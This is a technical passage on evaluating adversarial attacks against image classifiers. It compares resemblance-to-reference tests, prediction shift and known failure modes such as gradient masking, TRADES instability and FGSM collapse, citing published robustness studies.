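The shift counts any drop in the original label's probability as harm, but if the perturbation changes the correct label, for example by turning a 3 into an 8, a large shift is correct.

A small edit to a text can change its meaning. In one example from Henderson and colleagues, an attack added the words "cram cheesy" to a line ranking a film among an actor's best screen work, and the predicted probability that the review was positive fell from 1.00 to 0.34. That is a shift of 0.66, but the new line is arguably less positive, so the model may not have made a mistake.

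In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested how often people change their answer when a handwritten digit is altered. They altered MNIST images within an L∞ budget to look like other digits, partly with an algorithm and partly by hand, and showed them to 40 people. They counted a change of class when at least 70% of the people who labelled an image agreed on a new digit.

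| Budget | Made by algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A model that doesn't react to such images is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the original labels at a budget of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the images made by the algorithm, but matched people's labels on only 63% of them and on only 12% of the handmade images. An attack would score low on the change in predicted probability for most of these images, although many of them did expose mistakes.

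The makers of these images set out to draw another digit, so the images show that the budget allows a change of class, but not that ordinary attacks produce one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) offer better evidence on ordinary attacks in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on a very robust CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255. The model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, which three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled.

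The researchers judged an altered image valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 28% of the model's errors, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the model, and the researchers describe these images as clearly showing the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

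Three colleagues are a small panel, and some of the images may have been unclear before the attacks. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it would have misclassified about 630 of the 10,000 images without any attack. But the labellers did much better on the clean versions of the same 2,629 images, so the attacks must have caused much of the confusion.

The objection is strongest for robust models, because perturbations that fool them are also more likely to fool people. This matters for the MNIST results in *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels*, which come from an adversarially trained model and perturbations of up to 0.3. If one attack turns a 3 into a convincing 8 and another exploits a real flaw in the model, ranking them by the change in predicted probability may put the first attack ahead.

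A smaller budget reduces the problem but can't remove it if the norm doesn't match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier. People can check the images instead. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the invalid images from the test, their model's accuracy under attack rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

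## Strong attacks that do not resemble the reference

Low agreement with the reference gradient, or a large distance from the reference example, would prove an attack weak only if every strong attack had to resemble the reference. The case against this rests on three premises:

1. Many directions, even ones at right angles to each other, keep a useful share of the reference gradient's effect on the loss.
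2. The loss has many peaks of similar height within the budget, and they lie far apart.
3. Examples made on one model often fool another model whose gradient is almost perpendicular to the first one's.

The evidence for all of these is good, but much of it comes from experiments with large budgets. Other experiments also show that agreement between gradients helps attacks transfer.

### Many perpendicular directions

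If an image has only four pixels and the reference gradient is positive and equally large at each, FGSM brightens all four. Four other attacks could each darken a different pixel and brighten the other three. Each would agree with the reference on 75% of signs, which is a cosine of 0.5, and get half of FGSM's first-order gain. But any two of them would agree with each other on only two pixels, so their cosine would be zero. If a researcher used one of the four as the reference, the other three would score no better than random noise, although all four are equally strong.

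Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out how many such directions can exist. Let $g$ be the gradient in $d$ dimensions, and look for unit-length directions that are perpendicular to each other and each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with $g$. The largest possible number is

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\; d\right)$$

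The upper limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squares of the gradient's cosines with perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so $k\alpha^2 \le 1$. Rotating the $k$ directions until the gradient lies along the diagonal of the cube they form reaches the limit, because the gradient's cosine with every edge is then $1/\sqrt{k}$.

At $\alpha = 0.2$ there can be 25 mutually perpendicular directions, each with a fifth of the largest first-order gain possible under an L2 budget. Whether a fifth is enough to cause an error depends on the budget. If the loss is linear and a step of length $m$ along the gradient is just enough to cause an error, then a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ needs a cosine of at least $m/\varepsilon$ with the gradient. About $(\varepsilon/m)^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can meet this condition, which gives 25 when $\varepsilon = 5m$ and only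 the gradient direction itself when $\varepsilon = m$.

Tramèr and colleagues built sets of perpendicular directions for MNIST images and counted how many fooled a network within an L2 distance of 5. They also tried random perturbations from the space these directions span, and tested both kinds of perturbation on a second network of a similar type.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
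|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular perturbations that fooled the first network (average per image) | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Perpendicular perturbations that also fooled the second network | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Success of random perturbations from the same space, first network | 99% | 80% |
| Success of random perturbations from the same space, second network | 89% | 63% |

By the formula, 44 perpendicular directions can't all have a cosine above 0.15 with the gradient, so some successful attacks on a typical image must have resembled the reference very little. The budget was large, though. On an undefended MNIST network in the same paper, a step of 1.64 along the gradient was enough on average to change the prediction.

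These directions are perpendicular to each other but not to the gradient. In a separate test on a network with a different activation function, Tramèr and colleagues used second derivatives to estimate the loss and searched for the best perturbation at a right angle to the gradient (a cosine of zero). The perturbation they found didn't fool the model.

### Peaks that lie far apart

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry and colleagues report that many PGD restarts around each image ended at similar losses, but the solutions were not clustered. The L2 distances between pairs of solutions were close to the expected distance between two random points in the box, and the angles were close to 90°. Every run used the same attack on the same model with the true label. If one run served as the reference, most of the others would do badly on distance from the reference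 example, despite reaching about the same loss.

Some of this spread could be left over from the random starting points, since a pixel that hardly affects the loss can end up anywhere. But Mądry and colleagues found that the loss along the straight line between two solutions was clearly lower in the middle than at the ends. If the solutions differed only in pixels that don't matter, the loss would have stayed flat. The dip is also a problem for the distance test, because the midpoint is half as far from the reference example as the other solution is, yet it is the weaker example.

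Some of the successful perturbations even had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean input, so by a linear estimate, they should lower the loss. The paper doesn't report what fraction did. Curvature can explain this. Suppose moving a distance $t$ along the gradient changes the loss by $t + 2t^2$, with negative $t$ for moves against it. A step of 1 along the gradient raises the loss by 3, while a step of 1 against it lowers the loss slightly at first but raises it by 1 overall.

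In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved an ImageNet picture of an anemone fish directly against the gradient of VGG-16. This at first made the network more confident in the right label, but the network still misclassified the picture much sooner than when they moved the picture in a random direction.

### Transfer between models with different gradients

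An attacker who uses a surrogate model follows the surrogate's gradient, while the natural reference is the target's gradient. Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet classifiers on 100 images that all five classified correctly. The average cosine between the gradients of two different networks was only 0.01 to 0.04. The table shows the networks' accuracy on adversarial examples made with other networks. Perturbation size is the root-mean-square change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

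| Change to the images | Size | Accuracy of the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.6 | 67–86% |
| Small optimised perturbation | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% |
| Large optimised perturbation | 22.5–23.8 | 5–39% |
| One large gradient step | 23.5–23.7 | 7–25% |
| Perturbation optimised on four networks, tested on the fifth | 17.2–17.8 | 0–6% |

Noise of this size does some damage, but much less than the attacks. The simplest attack is a single step along the surrogate's gradient. With a cosine of 0.02, a step of size 23.5 goes as far along the target's own gradient as a direct step of about 0.5. For comparison, the small optimised perturbations, of size 1.2 to 1.6, fooled the network on every image under direct attack, and Liu and colleagues hadn't tried to make them as small as possible. So a perturbation with a tiny cosine can still be a substantial attack if it is very large. For the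 small perturbations, the same cosine is equivalent to a direct step of only about 0.03, and they hardly transferred.

The cosine at the clean input also doesn't measure how close two models' decision boundaries are. Tramèr and colleagues measured this distance for two undefended MNIST networks. Along the attack's direction, the first network's boundary was 1.64 from the clean input on average, and the second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first's. An attack that overshoots the first boundary by about 20% would therefore often fool both. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that don't share adversarial examples, notes that two boundaries can be arbitrarily close yet perpendicular almost everywhere. One can picture a finely jagged boundary running alongside a straight one.

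However, there is strong evidence that alignment matters. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) starts from a first-order approximation in which a transferred L2 attack keeps a fraction of the direct attack's gain equal to the cosine between the two models' gradients. The paper tests this on handwritten 8s and 9s and on Android malware, using models from logistic regression to neural networks. Pairs of models with a higher cosine had significantly higher error rates under transferred attacks, relative to direct attacks.

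A correlation like this could arise because similar models have both similar gradients and similar weaknesses. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained eight pairs of small MNIST networks to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer success rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular pairs. Training two networks to have parallel gradients probably makes them alike in other ways too, but the gap is very large. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) also reports that attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models transfer less as gradients become less aligned.

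These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues. For a given target and budget, a higher cosine makes a transferred attack stronger, but a large enough budget can make up for a low cosine. Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment only a relative measure of transferability, because the damage also depends on the size of the target's gradients.

The ImageNet results show why different targets are hard to compare. Large optimised perturbations made on one ResNet left other ResNets with 13% to 23% accuracy and GoogLeNet with 11% to 18%. Yet the cosine was only 0.01 with GoogLeNet, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 between ResNets. Random noise of this size also harmed GoogLeNet most, so it may have been easier to fool.

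*Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) seems to provide only weak evidence against alignment. It reports a rank correlation of 0.20 between the cosine at the clean input and the damage from transferred attacks, with a p-value of 0.70. These values imply a sample of only about six pairs of models. The researchers also came to suspect that a surrogate model had produced the differences in damage. If so, there was no real effect for the cosine to predict.

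### How quickly the gradient changes

Whether a strong attack can have a low cosine at the clean input depends largely on how much the gradient changes within the budget. *TRS* calls a model $\beta$-smooth if its loss gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of L2 distance. An attack that uses the whole L2 budget $\varepsilon$, and whose perturbation has a cosine of $c$ with the clean gradient $g$, then raises the loss by at most

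$$\varepsilon\|g\|_2\, c + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2$$

A straight step along the gradient raises it by at least $\varepsilon\|g\|_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2$. The attack can match that step only if

$$\beta\varepsilon \ge (1-c)\,\|g\|_2$$

The left side is the most that the gradient can change between the clean input and the edge of the budget. A perturbation at right angles to the gradient can therefore match the straight step only if the gradient can change by at least its own length. If it cannot change that much, an attack with a cosine of zero must be weaker than the straight step.

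*TRS* proves that perpendicular gradients alone don't prevent transfer, but they do limit it when the models are smooth. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses a similar bound, in which both a smoother surrogate and better-aligned gradients raise the guaranteed rate of transfer.

The gradient of an ordinary image classifier changes very quickly as the picture changes. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) added random noise of up to 1/255 to ImageNet pictures and compared the gradients before and after. The average cosine was between 0.36 and 0.90 for eight ordinary models, and between 0.98 and 1.00 for three adversarially trained ones. It was 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50, so if the gradient's length stayed the same, the gradient changed by about 85% of that length. Their ImageNet attacks usually allowed changes 16 times as large as this noise. If a surrogate's gradient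 had a cosine of 0.36 with the least steady model's gradient, it would match that gradient as closely as the gradient matches itself after an almost invisible change to the picture.

A low cosine at the clean input is therefore stronger evidence that an attack is weak when the model is robust than when it is ordinary. The cosine is more informative for the models in *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* because they were adversarially trained, but the gradient can still change a lot within an L∞ budget of 0.3.

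### When low resemblance is a warning

The best defence of resemblance looks at the attack's own path. Let $\delta_t$ be the attack's step number $t$, and $g_t$ the reference gradient at the point where the attack takes that step. For small steps,

$$L(x_{\text{adv}}, y) - L(x, y) \approx \sum_t g_t \cdot \delta_t$$

This holds for any attack that starts at the clean input, whatever loss it uses. To be strong, the attack must raise the loss on the true label, so its steps must on balance agree with the reference gradient. The agreement can be slight and concentrated in a few steps where the gradient is large, so the average cosine could be close to zero.

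PGD runs that end far apart meet this condition easily, because each follows the reference gradient at every point it visits. Their spread is a good argument against relying on distance from the reference example or on the cosine at the clean input, but it doesn't show that an attack can ignore the reference gradient altogether.

Jiang and Chen's results also favour measuring alignment along the attack's path. They studied a common technique for transfer attacks, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, and tested whether changes in the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradient signs predicted which images' outcomes the technique reversed. Changes at the clean input did not predict these reversals in any of eight pairs of models (median correlation 0.02). Changes averaged over the attack's ten steps predicted them significantly in all eight pairs, but the median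 correlation was only 0.22, so alignment along the path explained about 5% of the variation between images.

In simple enough models, strong attacks resemble each other. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer linear networks that compress many input features into a few hidden dimensions. In such a network, one can calculate the best direction for moving an input from one class towards another. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.97 with that direction, while random perturbations averaged zero. Transfer between networks also rose from 5% to 98% as their feature arrangements became more similar. An attack with a low cosine in this setting has missed the best direction. Real image classifiers are much less linear, but the result shows that a low cosine can be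 a sign of a weak attack.

When an attacker lacks the true label, it helps to ask what would happen if the attack fully achieved its own goal. The backward-corrected loss with a single complementary label is a bad case. For the cat image with the label "not fox", it equals

$$-\log p_{\text{cat}} - \log p_{\text{dog}} + \log p_{\text{fox}}$$

Suppose the attack changes the probabilities of cat, dog and fox from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.90, 0.001 and 0.099. Its loss rises from about −0.6 to 4.7, which is a very good result by the attack's own standard, but the model is now more confident in the right answer, cat. Such an attack lowers the probability of the true label only to the extent that its steps happen to agree with the reference gradient, so a low cosine between the two along its path is a serious warning.

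An attack towards a random wrong class can be strong even if its path barely resembles the reference's, because reaching that class leaves little probability for the true label. A low cosine similarity to the reference still suggests that the attack may run out of budget before it reaches the class.

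## When the reference attack is itself weak

An attack that copies the reference perfectly has a cosine of 1 and a distance of 0, and it fails on every image where the reference fails. An attack that succeeds on those images must differ from the reference there, so it scores worse on both tests even though it is stronger. This matters because several common reference attacks have failed badly.

### Gradient masking

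Gradient masking is a state in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although harmful perturbations exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they describe three kinds:

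- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because part of the defence isn't differentiable or causes numerical errors. JPEG compression, for example, rounds its output, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect at all.
- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence randomly alters the input or the network.
- Exploding and vanishing gradients come from defences that run a network many times in a row on its own output. The gradient is then a product of so many factors that it becomes uselessly large or small.

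Athalye and colleagues found a way round each problem. For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the defence as usual but computes the gradient as if the part causing the problem were a similar smooth function, often one that returns its input unchanged. For stochastic gradients, the attacker averages many gradients before each step. For long chains of computation, the attacker searches over different variables so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain. These attacks left six of the seven defences with 0% to 9% accuracy and the seventh with 55%, when tested without extra adversarial training.

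Averaging an attack's gradients can reverse a conclusion about a defence. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that injecting random noise made two image classifiers look more robust to FGSM and ten-step PGD. When the attacks averaged their gradients, the classifiers were less robust with the noise than without it.

Masking can also affect one norm more than another. The adversarially trained MNIST network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* resists L∞ attacks well. But PGD failed to find L2 adversarial examples even at a budget of 4.5, which is enough to change which digit a person sees, while an attack that uses only the model's decisions was much more successful. The network's first layer had learned to threshold the pixels, which probably blocked the gradient.

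### An overestimate that depends on the random seed

Masking can appear even in a defence that wasn't designed to use it. TRADES makes its training examples by maximising KL divergence, then adjusts the weights to reduce both the loss on clean images and that divergence, weighted by β.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Some runs were "unstable" even though only the random seed differed. The table compares the accuracy of a regular network with that of an unstable one.

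| Attack | Regular | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 21.3% | 18.9% |
| FAB | 21.7% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack (the previous four together) | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Auto-PGD starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when the loss stops rising reliably. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and uses the model's scores to decide which to keep.

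The unstable network is about half as robust as the other, but it appears more robust under ten-step PGD. An attack that copied this PGD perfectly would leave it with 28.7% accuracy, while Square Attack leaves it with 12.2% despite using less information. Auto-PGD closes more than half of this gap using gradients alone, so part of the problem is that ten plain PGD steps are too few for such a network.

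Li and colleagues called a run unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 percentage points higher than under Square Attack. With β at 3, seven of ten runs were unstable with batches of 256 images, all ten with batches of 128, and none with batches of 512. Every CIFAR-100 run with β at 1 was unstable, but almost none with β at 6. On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs was unstable. Lowering the learning rate during training didn't remove the instability. Three such runs with β at 1 averaged 28.8% accuracy under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

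To find out when a run went wrong, Li and colleagues used a cosine that needs no reference attack. Let $s^{(i)}$ be the signs of the gradient at step $i$ of an attack with $k$ steps. The step-wise gradient cosine similarity is the average over all pairs of different steps:

$$\text{SGCS} = \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \cos\left(s^{(i)}, s^{(j)}\right)$$

The score measures how similar the gradients are across steps, averaged over the images. It would be 1 if the loss were linear within the budget, since every step would then have the same gradient, and about 0 if the steps' gradients were unrelated. In an unstable run, this score and FOSC, which measures convergence, both changed sharply within the same epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy under PGD hardly moved. Plots of the loss around the images also showed a much more jagged surface than for a regular network.

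The step-wise cosine measures how steady the gradient is, not how useful it is. A gradient that pointed in the same wrong direction at every step would score 1. An attack that has reached a peak and keeps stepping back and forth across it would score low, although it has succeeded. FOSC helps identify the second case because it is close to zero when an attack has converged.

Li and colleagues think the network learns to resist the perturbations that TRADES makes, without becoming robust to others. When a run became unstable, training accuracy on altered images rose towards accuracy on clean ones and sometimes passed it. As a remedy, they added random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold. With the seeds that had produced unstable networks, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, and accuracy under PGD fell from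 27.6% to 24.5%. Both new figures are almost the same as in regular runs. This is good evidence that training can recover from the unstable state, but it doesn't establish what causes the instability.

### Gradients that round to zero

PGD with cross-entropy can also fail because the model is too confident. The loss gradient weights the true class's score by $p_y - 1$ and every other class's score by its probability, so all the weights approach zero as $p_y$ approaches 1. An L∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so small values do no harm by themselves. But when a value is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, PGD leaves that coordinate unchanged. In single precision, the usual number format, $1 - p_y$ rounds to zero once the true class's score leads by about 17, and the other probabilities round to zero at a lead of roughly 100.

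Attacks can avoid the rounding of cross-entropy weights to zero by maximising a margin loss, which is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the true class's score. Its gradient is $\nabla_x Z_j - \nabla_x Z_y$, where $y$ is the true class and $j$ is the highest-scoring wrong class, so the weights on the two score gradients are always 1 and −1. Suppose the true class is cat, and the scores for cat, dog and fox are 300, 150 and 0. The weights in the cross-entropy gradient all round to zero, but the margin loss still gives dog a weight of 1 and cat a weight of −1.

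Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy on which the cross-entropy gradient was zero at almost every coordinate. They ran their own Auto-PGD and six versions of PGD that differed in step size and use of momentum. All seven attacks left 78.94% accuracy with cross-entropy and between 40% and 42% with the margin loss. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, also made the cross-entropy attack much stronger. On another model, Auto-PGD left 89.5% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with a targeted version of the DLR loss.

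A researcher who compared a cross-entropy reference with the other six attacks would have found perfect agreement on accuracy, because they all had the same fault. The cosine can fail here too. In a two-class model, the exact gradients of cross-entropy and the margin loss point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. But once the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, the computed cosine is undefined, even though the best direction hasn't changed.

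No single loss is best on every model. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a defence that has an extra class for inputs it rejects. Auto-PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR. The model gave nearly equal scores to all classes on unusual inputs, so the denominator of the DLR loss was almost zero. DLR did even worse against a defence that detects adversarial examples, reducing accuracy only to 68%, compared with 3% for cross-entropy.

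### One-step references

FGSM is a tempting reference because it needs only one gradient, but it can become worthless on a model that has trained against it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the wider of two CIFAR-10 networks had the following accuracy at a budget of 8/255:

| Test images | Trained on FGSM examples | Trained on PGD examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.3% | 87.3% |
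| FGSM | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classifies FGSM examples more accurately than clean images, an effect Kurakin and colleagues also saw. On this network, a perfect copy of FGSM would be worse than no attack, while PGD fools the network on every image.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed another CIFAR-10 network as it trained on FGSM examples. At first, FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

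Their explanation starts from the fact that FGSM is sure to find the best perturbation if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box. They measured how close the gradient is to constant using gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at the clean input and the gradient at a random point in the box. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch of the collapse, and the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations dropped at the same time.

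With PGD as the reference, that drop in cosine similarity correctly indicates a problem with FGSM. But the measure is symmetric, so with FGSM as the reference, the same drop would count against PGD. The drop alone therefore can't identify which attack has failed.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found the collapse in a network with one layer of four filters, where they could see what happened. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified fine noise. On a clean image, most of its outputs were negative, and the network's activation function sets negative values to zero, which blocks the gradient there. A little random noise made nearly half of the outputs positive, so the gradient changed almost completely. When they removed this filter, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

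They couldn't identify such filters in deep networks. However, adding a penalty for low alignment to FGSM training prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets as large as 32/255, which supports their account. Networks trained with two-step PGD also collapsed at larger budgets, so the problem isn't limited to single-step attacks.

FGSM can be a reasonable reference at small budgets, where the loss is often close to linear and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD. Measuring gradient alignment is a quick way to check for this linearity before relying on FGSM, since it takes only two gradients per image.

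### A reference that varies between runs

In *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yan and Ng (2021) describe a classifier that briefly retrains itself for each input. It predicts a class, attacks the input to find a likely alternative, and then trains on random images from those two classes before giving its answer. Because the images are random, the retrained model is slightly different each time, even for the same input.

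Yan and Ng computed this model's gradient twice for each of 100 CIFAR-10 images. The signs of the two gradients differed on 8.73% of the pixels, so the cosine between the sign vectors was 0.83. If one run serves as the reference, repeating the same attack would score only 0.83 at the first step, and a different attack with that score would match the reference as closely as the repeat does.

Attacks that estimate gradients from queries were much less consistent. One method moves a single pixel up and down by 0.0001 and compares the model's scores. The two queries go to differently retrained models, whose scores probably differ by more than such a small step could cause. When Yan and Ng repeated the estimates, 46% changed sign, though they tested only one pixel per image. For another method, which uses only the predicted label, 58% changed sign. That method also relies on random directions,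 so some of its inconsistency might remain on a fixed model, but Yan and Ng don't give that comparison.

When a randomised model makes the reference gradient noisy, the natural remedy is to average several gradients. Suppose each gradient is the sum of a fixed average gradient and random noise three times as long, and the noise is at right angles to the average gradient and to the noise in other runs. A single gradient then has a cosine of 0.32 with the average gradient, and two single gradients have a cosine of 0.10 with each other. The mean of 20 gradients, the number that Croce and Hein use for randomised defences, has a cosine of 0.83 with the average gradient. Anyone using a randomised model should therefore report how well the reference agrees with a repeat of itself, as well as how well other attacks agree with it.

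Averaging gradients is slow when the model retrains for every query. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) gives this as one reason such defences are hard to test, along with steps that aren't differentiable. The faster version of Yan and Ng's method took 7.75 seconds per image, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 gradients per step would take more than four hours for one image.

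Yan and Ng report that retraining raised accuracy under PGD from 46.8% to 64.5%. But they tested the model on the same adversarial examples before and after retraining, so the attack on the retrained model was transferred. The result shows that the retrained model resists many examples made for the original, which is much easier than resisting examples made for the retrained model itself.

### Checking a reference

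Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples when gradient-based attacks don't.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

The unstable TRADES network showed the second sign. The third is a sign of failure because an attacker with no limit on the size of the change could replace the image with one from another class.

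Pintor and colleagues turned ideas like these into six ordered, automatic checks. Researchers run two of them on about ten images before the full attack. The gradient should exist and not be zero, and the loss should change by less than 10% on average when the image is randomly changed by an L2 distance of up to 0.001. If either check fails, the researcher should replace the part of the model causing the problem with a smooth approximation or average the gradients.

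After running the attack, researchers should make three checks. The first is whether the attack found a successful example along the way but didn't return it. Standard PGD in four popular software libraries had this fault, because it returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the model. The distance test would then also compare against the wrong image. The second check is whether the best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps, in which case the attack needs more steps or a different step size. The third, for attacks on a substitute model, is whether the examples also fool the real one. If an attack passes all these checks but still fails, the last test is to run it without a budget.

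Pintor and colleagues applied the checks to seven defences, six of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than first reported. They added the seventh, which has an extra class for rejected inputs, to show that the checks also work on defences that detect adversarial examples. The table shows each defence's accuracy on 100 images before and after they repaired the attack.

| Defence | Main fault in the original attack | Before | After |
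|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients rounded to zero | 95% | 1% |
| Network that keeps only its largest activations | Noisy gradients, without averaging | 67% | 9% |
| Random transformations of the image | Random gradients, without averaging | 32% | 0% |
| Group of diverse networks | Only ten steps | 48% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial examples | Very small gradients and too few steps | 77% | 1% |
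| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Extra class for rejected inputs | Attack stopped early or got stuck in the extra class | 75% | 3% |

Pintor and colleagues point out that a reference can pass every check and still be weak, because the checks cover only known failures. A reference that fails a check isn't necessarily very weak, though. Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent defences with Auto-PGD and judged all six evaluations unreliable, because attacks without a budget failed on at least two of ten images. One of the six still had 55% to 59% accuracy under the ordinary budget. Croce and Hein had measured 59.5% for the same defence with all four attacks in AutoAttack, so the other attacks hadn't revealed a large weakness.

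A safer reference combines several attacks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, including attacks that use different losses and at least one that doesn't use gradients. For each image, the researcher can then use the example that most raises the loss on the true label. This gives a better standard for judging strength, but the reference examples may come from different attacks for different images, so resemblance to them is even harder to interpret.

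Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network kept 93.2% accuracy against PGD with one starting point and the same settings as the reference attack in Zhou and colleagues' *Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels*. Its accuracy was 88.5% against AutoAttack and 88.6% against Square Attack alone. If Zhou and colleagues' network behaved similarly, their reference attack missed some adversarial examples but was still fairly good.

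## Reading the tests together

To compare all the tests on the same attacks, we can turn the ten-input example into a complete classifier. Suppose it is a linear two-class model with a margin of 2 on the clean input, and the L∞ budget is 0.2. Moving in the reference's direction lowers the margin by 10 per unit at the most sensitive input and by 1 per unit at each of the other nine. The reference attack, FGSM with the true label, therefore lowers the margin by 0.2 × (10 + 9) = 3.8, to −1.8. The probability of the true label is $1/(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, so it falls from 0.88 to 0.14.

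Attack A gets only the most sensitive input wrong. B gets that input and four of the others right, and C gets it and five of the others right. The last row gives averages over all possible choices of random signs.

| Attack | Cosine between signs | L1 distance from clean input | L1 distance from reference example | Margin | Probability of true label | Prediction shift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
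| None | undefined | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0 | No |
| Reference | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.8 | 0.14 | 0.74 | Yes |
| A | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.90 | −0.02 | No |
| B | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | No |
| C | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Random signs | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 25% of the time |

A scores far better than B and C on both resemblance tests, yet it is the only attack that helps the model. B scores the same as random noise on both tests, but it shifts the prediction more than twice as much as noise does on average.

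Only the reference and C cause an error, but this depends on the budget. The reference needs a budget of just over 0.105, C needs 0.182 and B needs 0.222. At 0.15 only the reference would succeed, and at 0.25 all three would. The order of the attacks by probability stays the same at every budget in this linear model.

C's error is also less impressive than it looks, because random signs would cause an error a quarter of the time. They do so whenever they are right for the most sensitive input and for most of the others. In a real image with thousands of coordinates, the contributions of random signs mostly cancel, so they would rarely cause an error.

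### What each combination suggests

In the table below, "strong" means the attack's shift is much larger than that of random noise of the same size, and close to the largest shift any attack has achieved on the same input.

| Resembles the reference | Strong | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The attack works in much the same way as the reference | Whether a different kind of attack does better |
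| Yes | No | The reference is weak too, or the attack is wrong at the few coordinates that matter most | The reference's own shift, and agreement weighted by gradient magnitude |
| No | Yes | The attack reaches a high loss by another route | Whether the example is within the budget and still shows the original class |
| No | No | The attack is probably poor | Whether the reference is strong on the same input |

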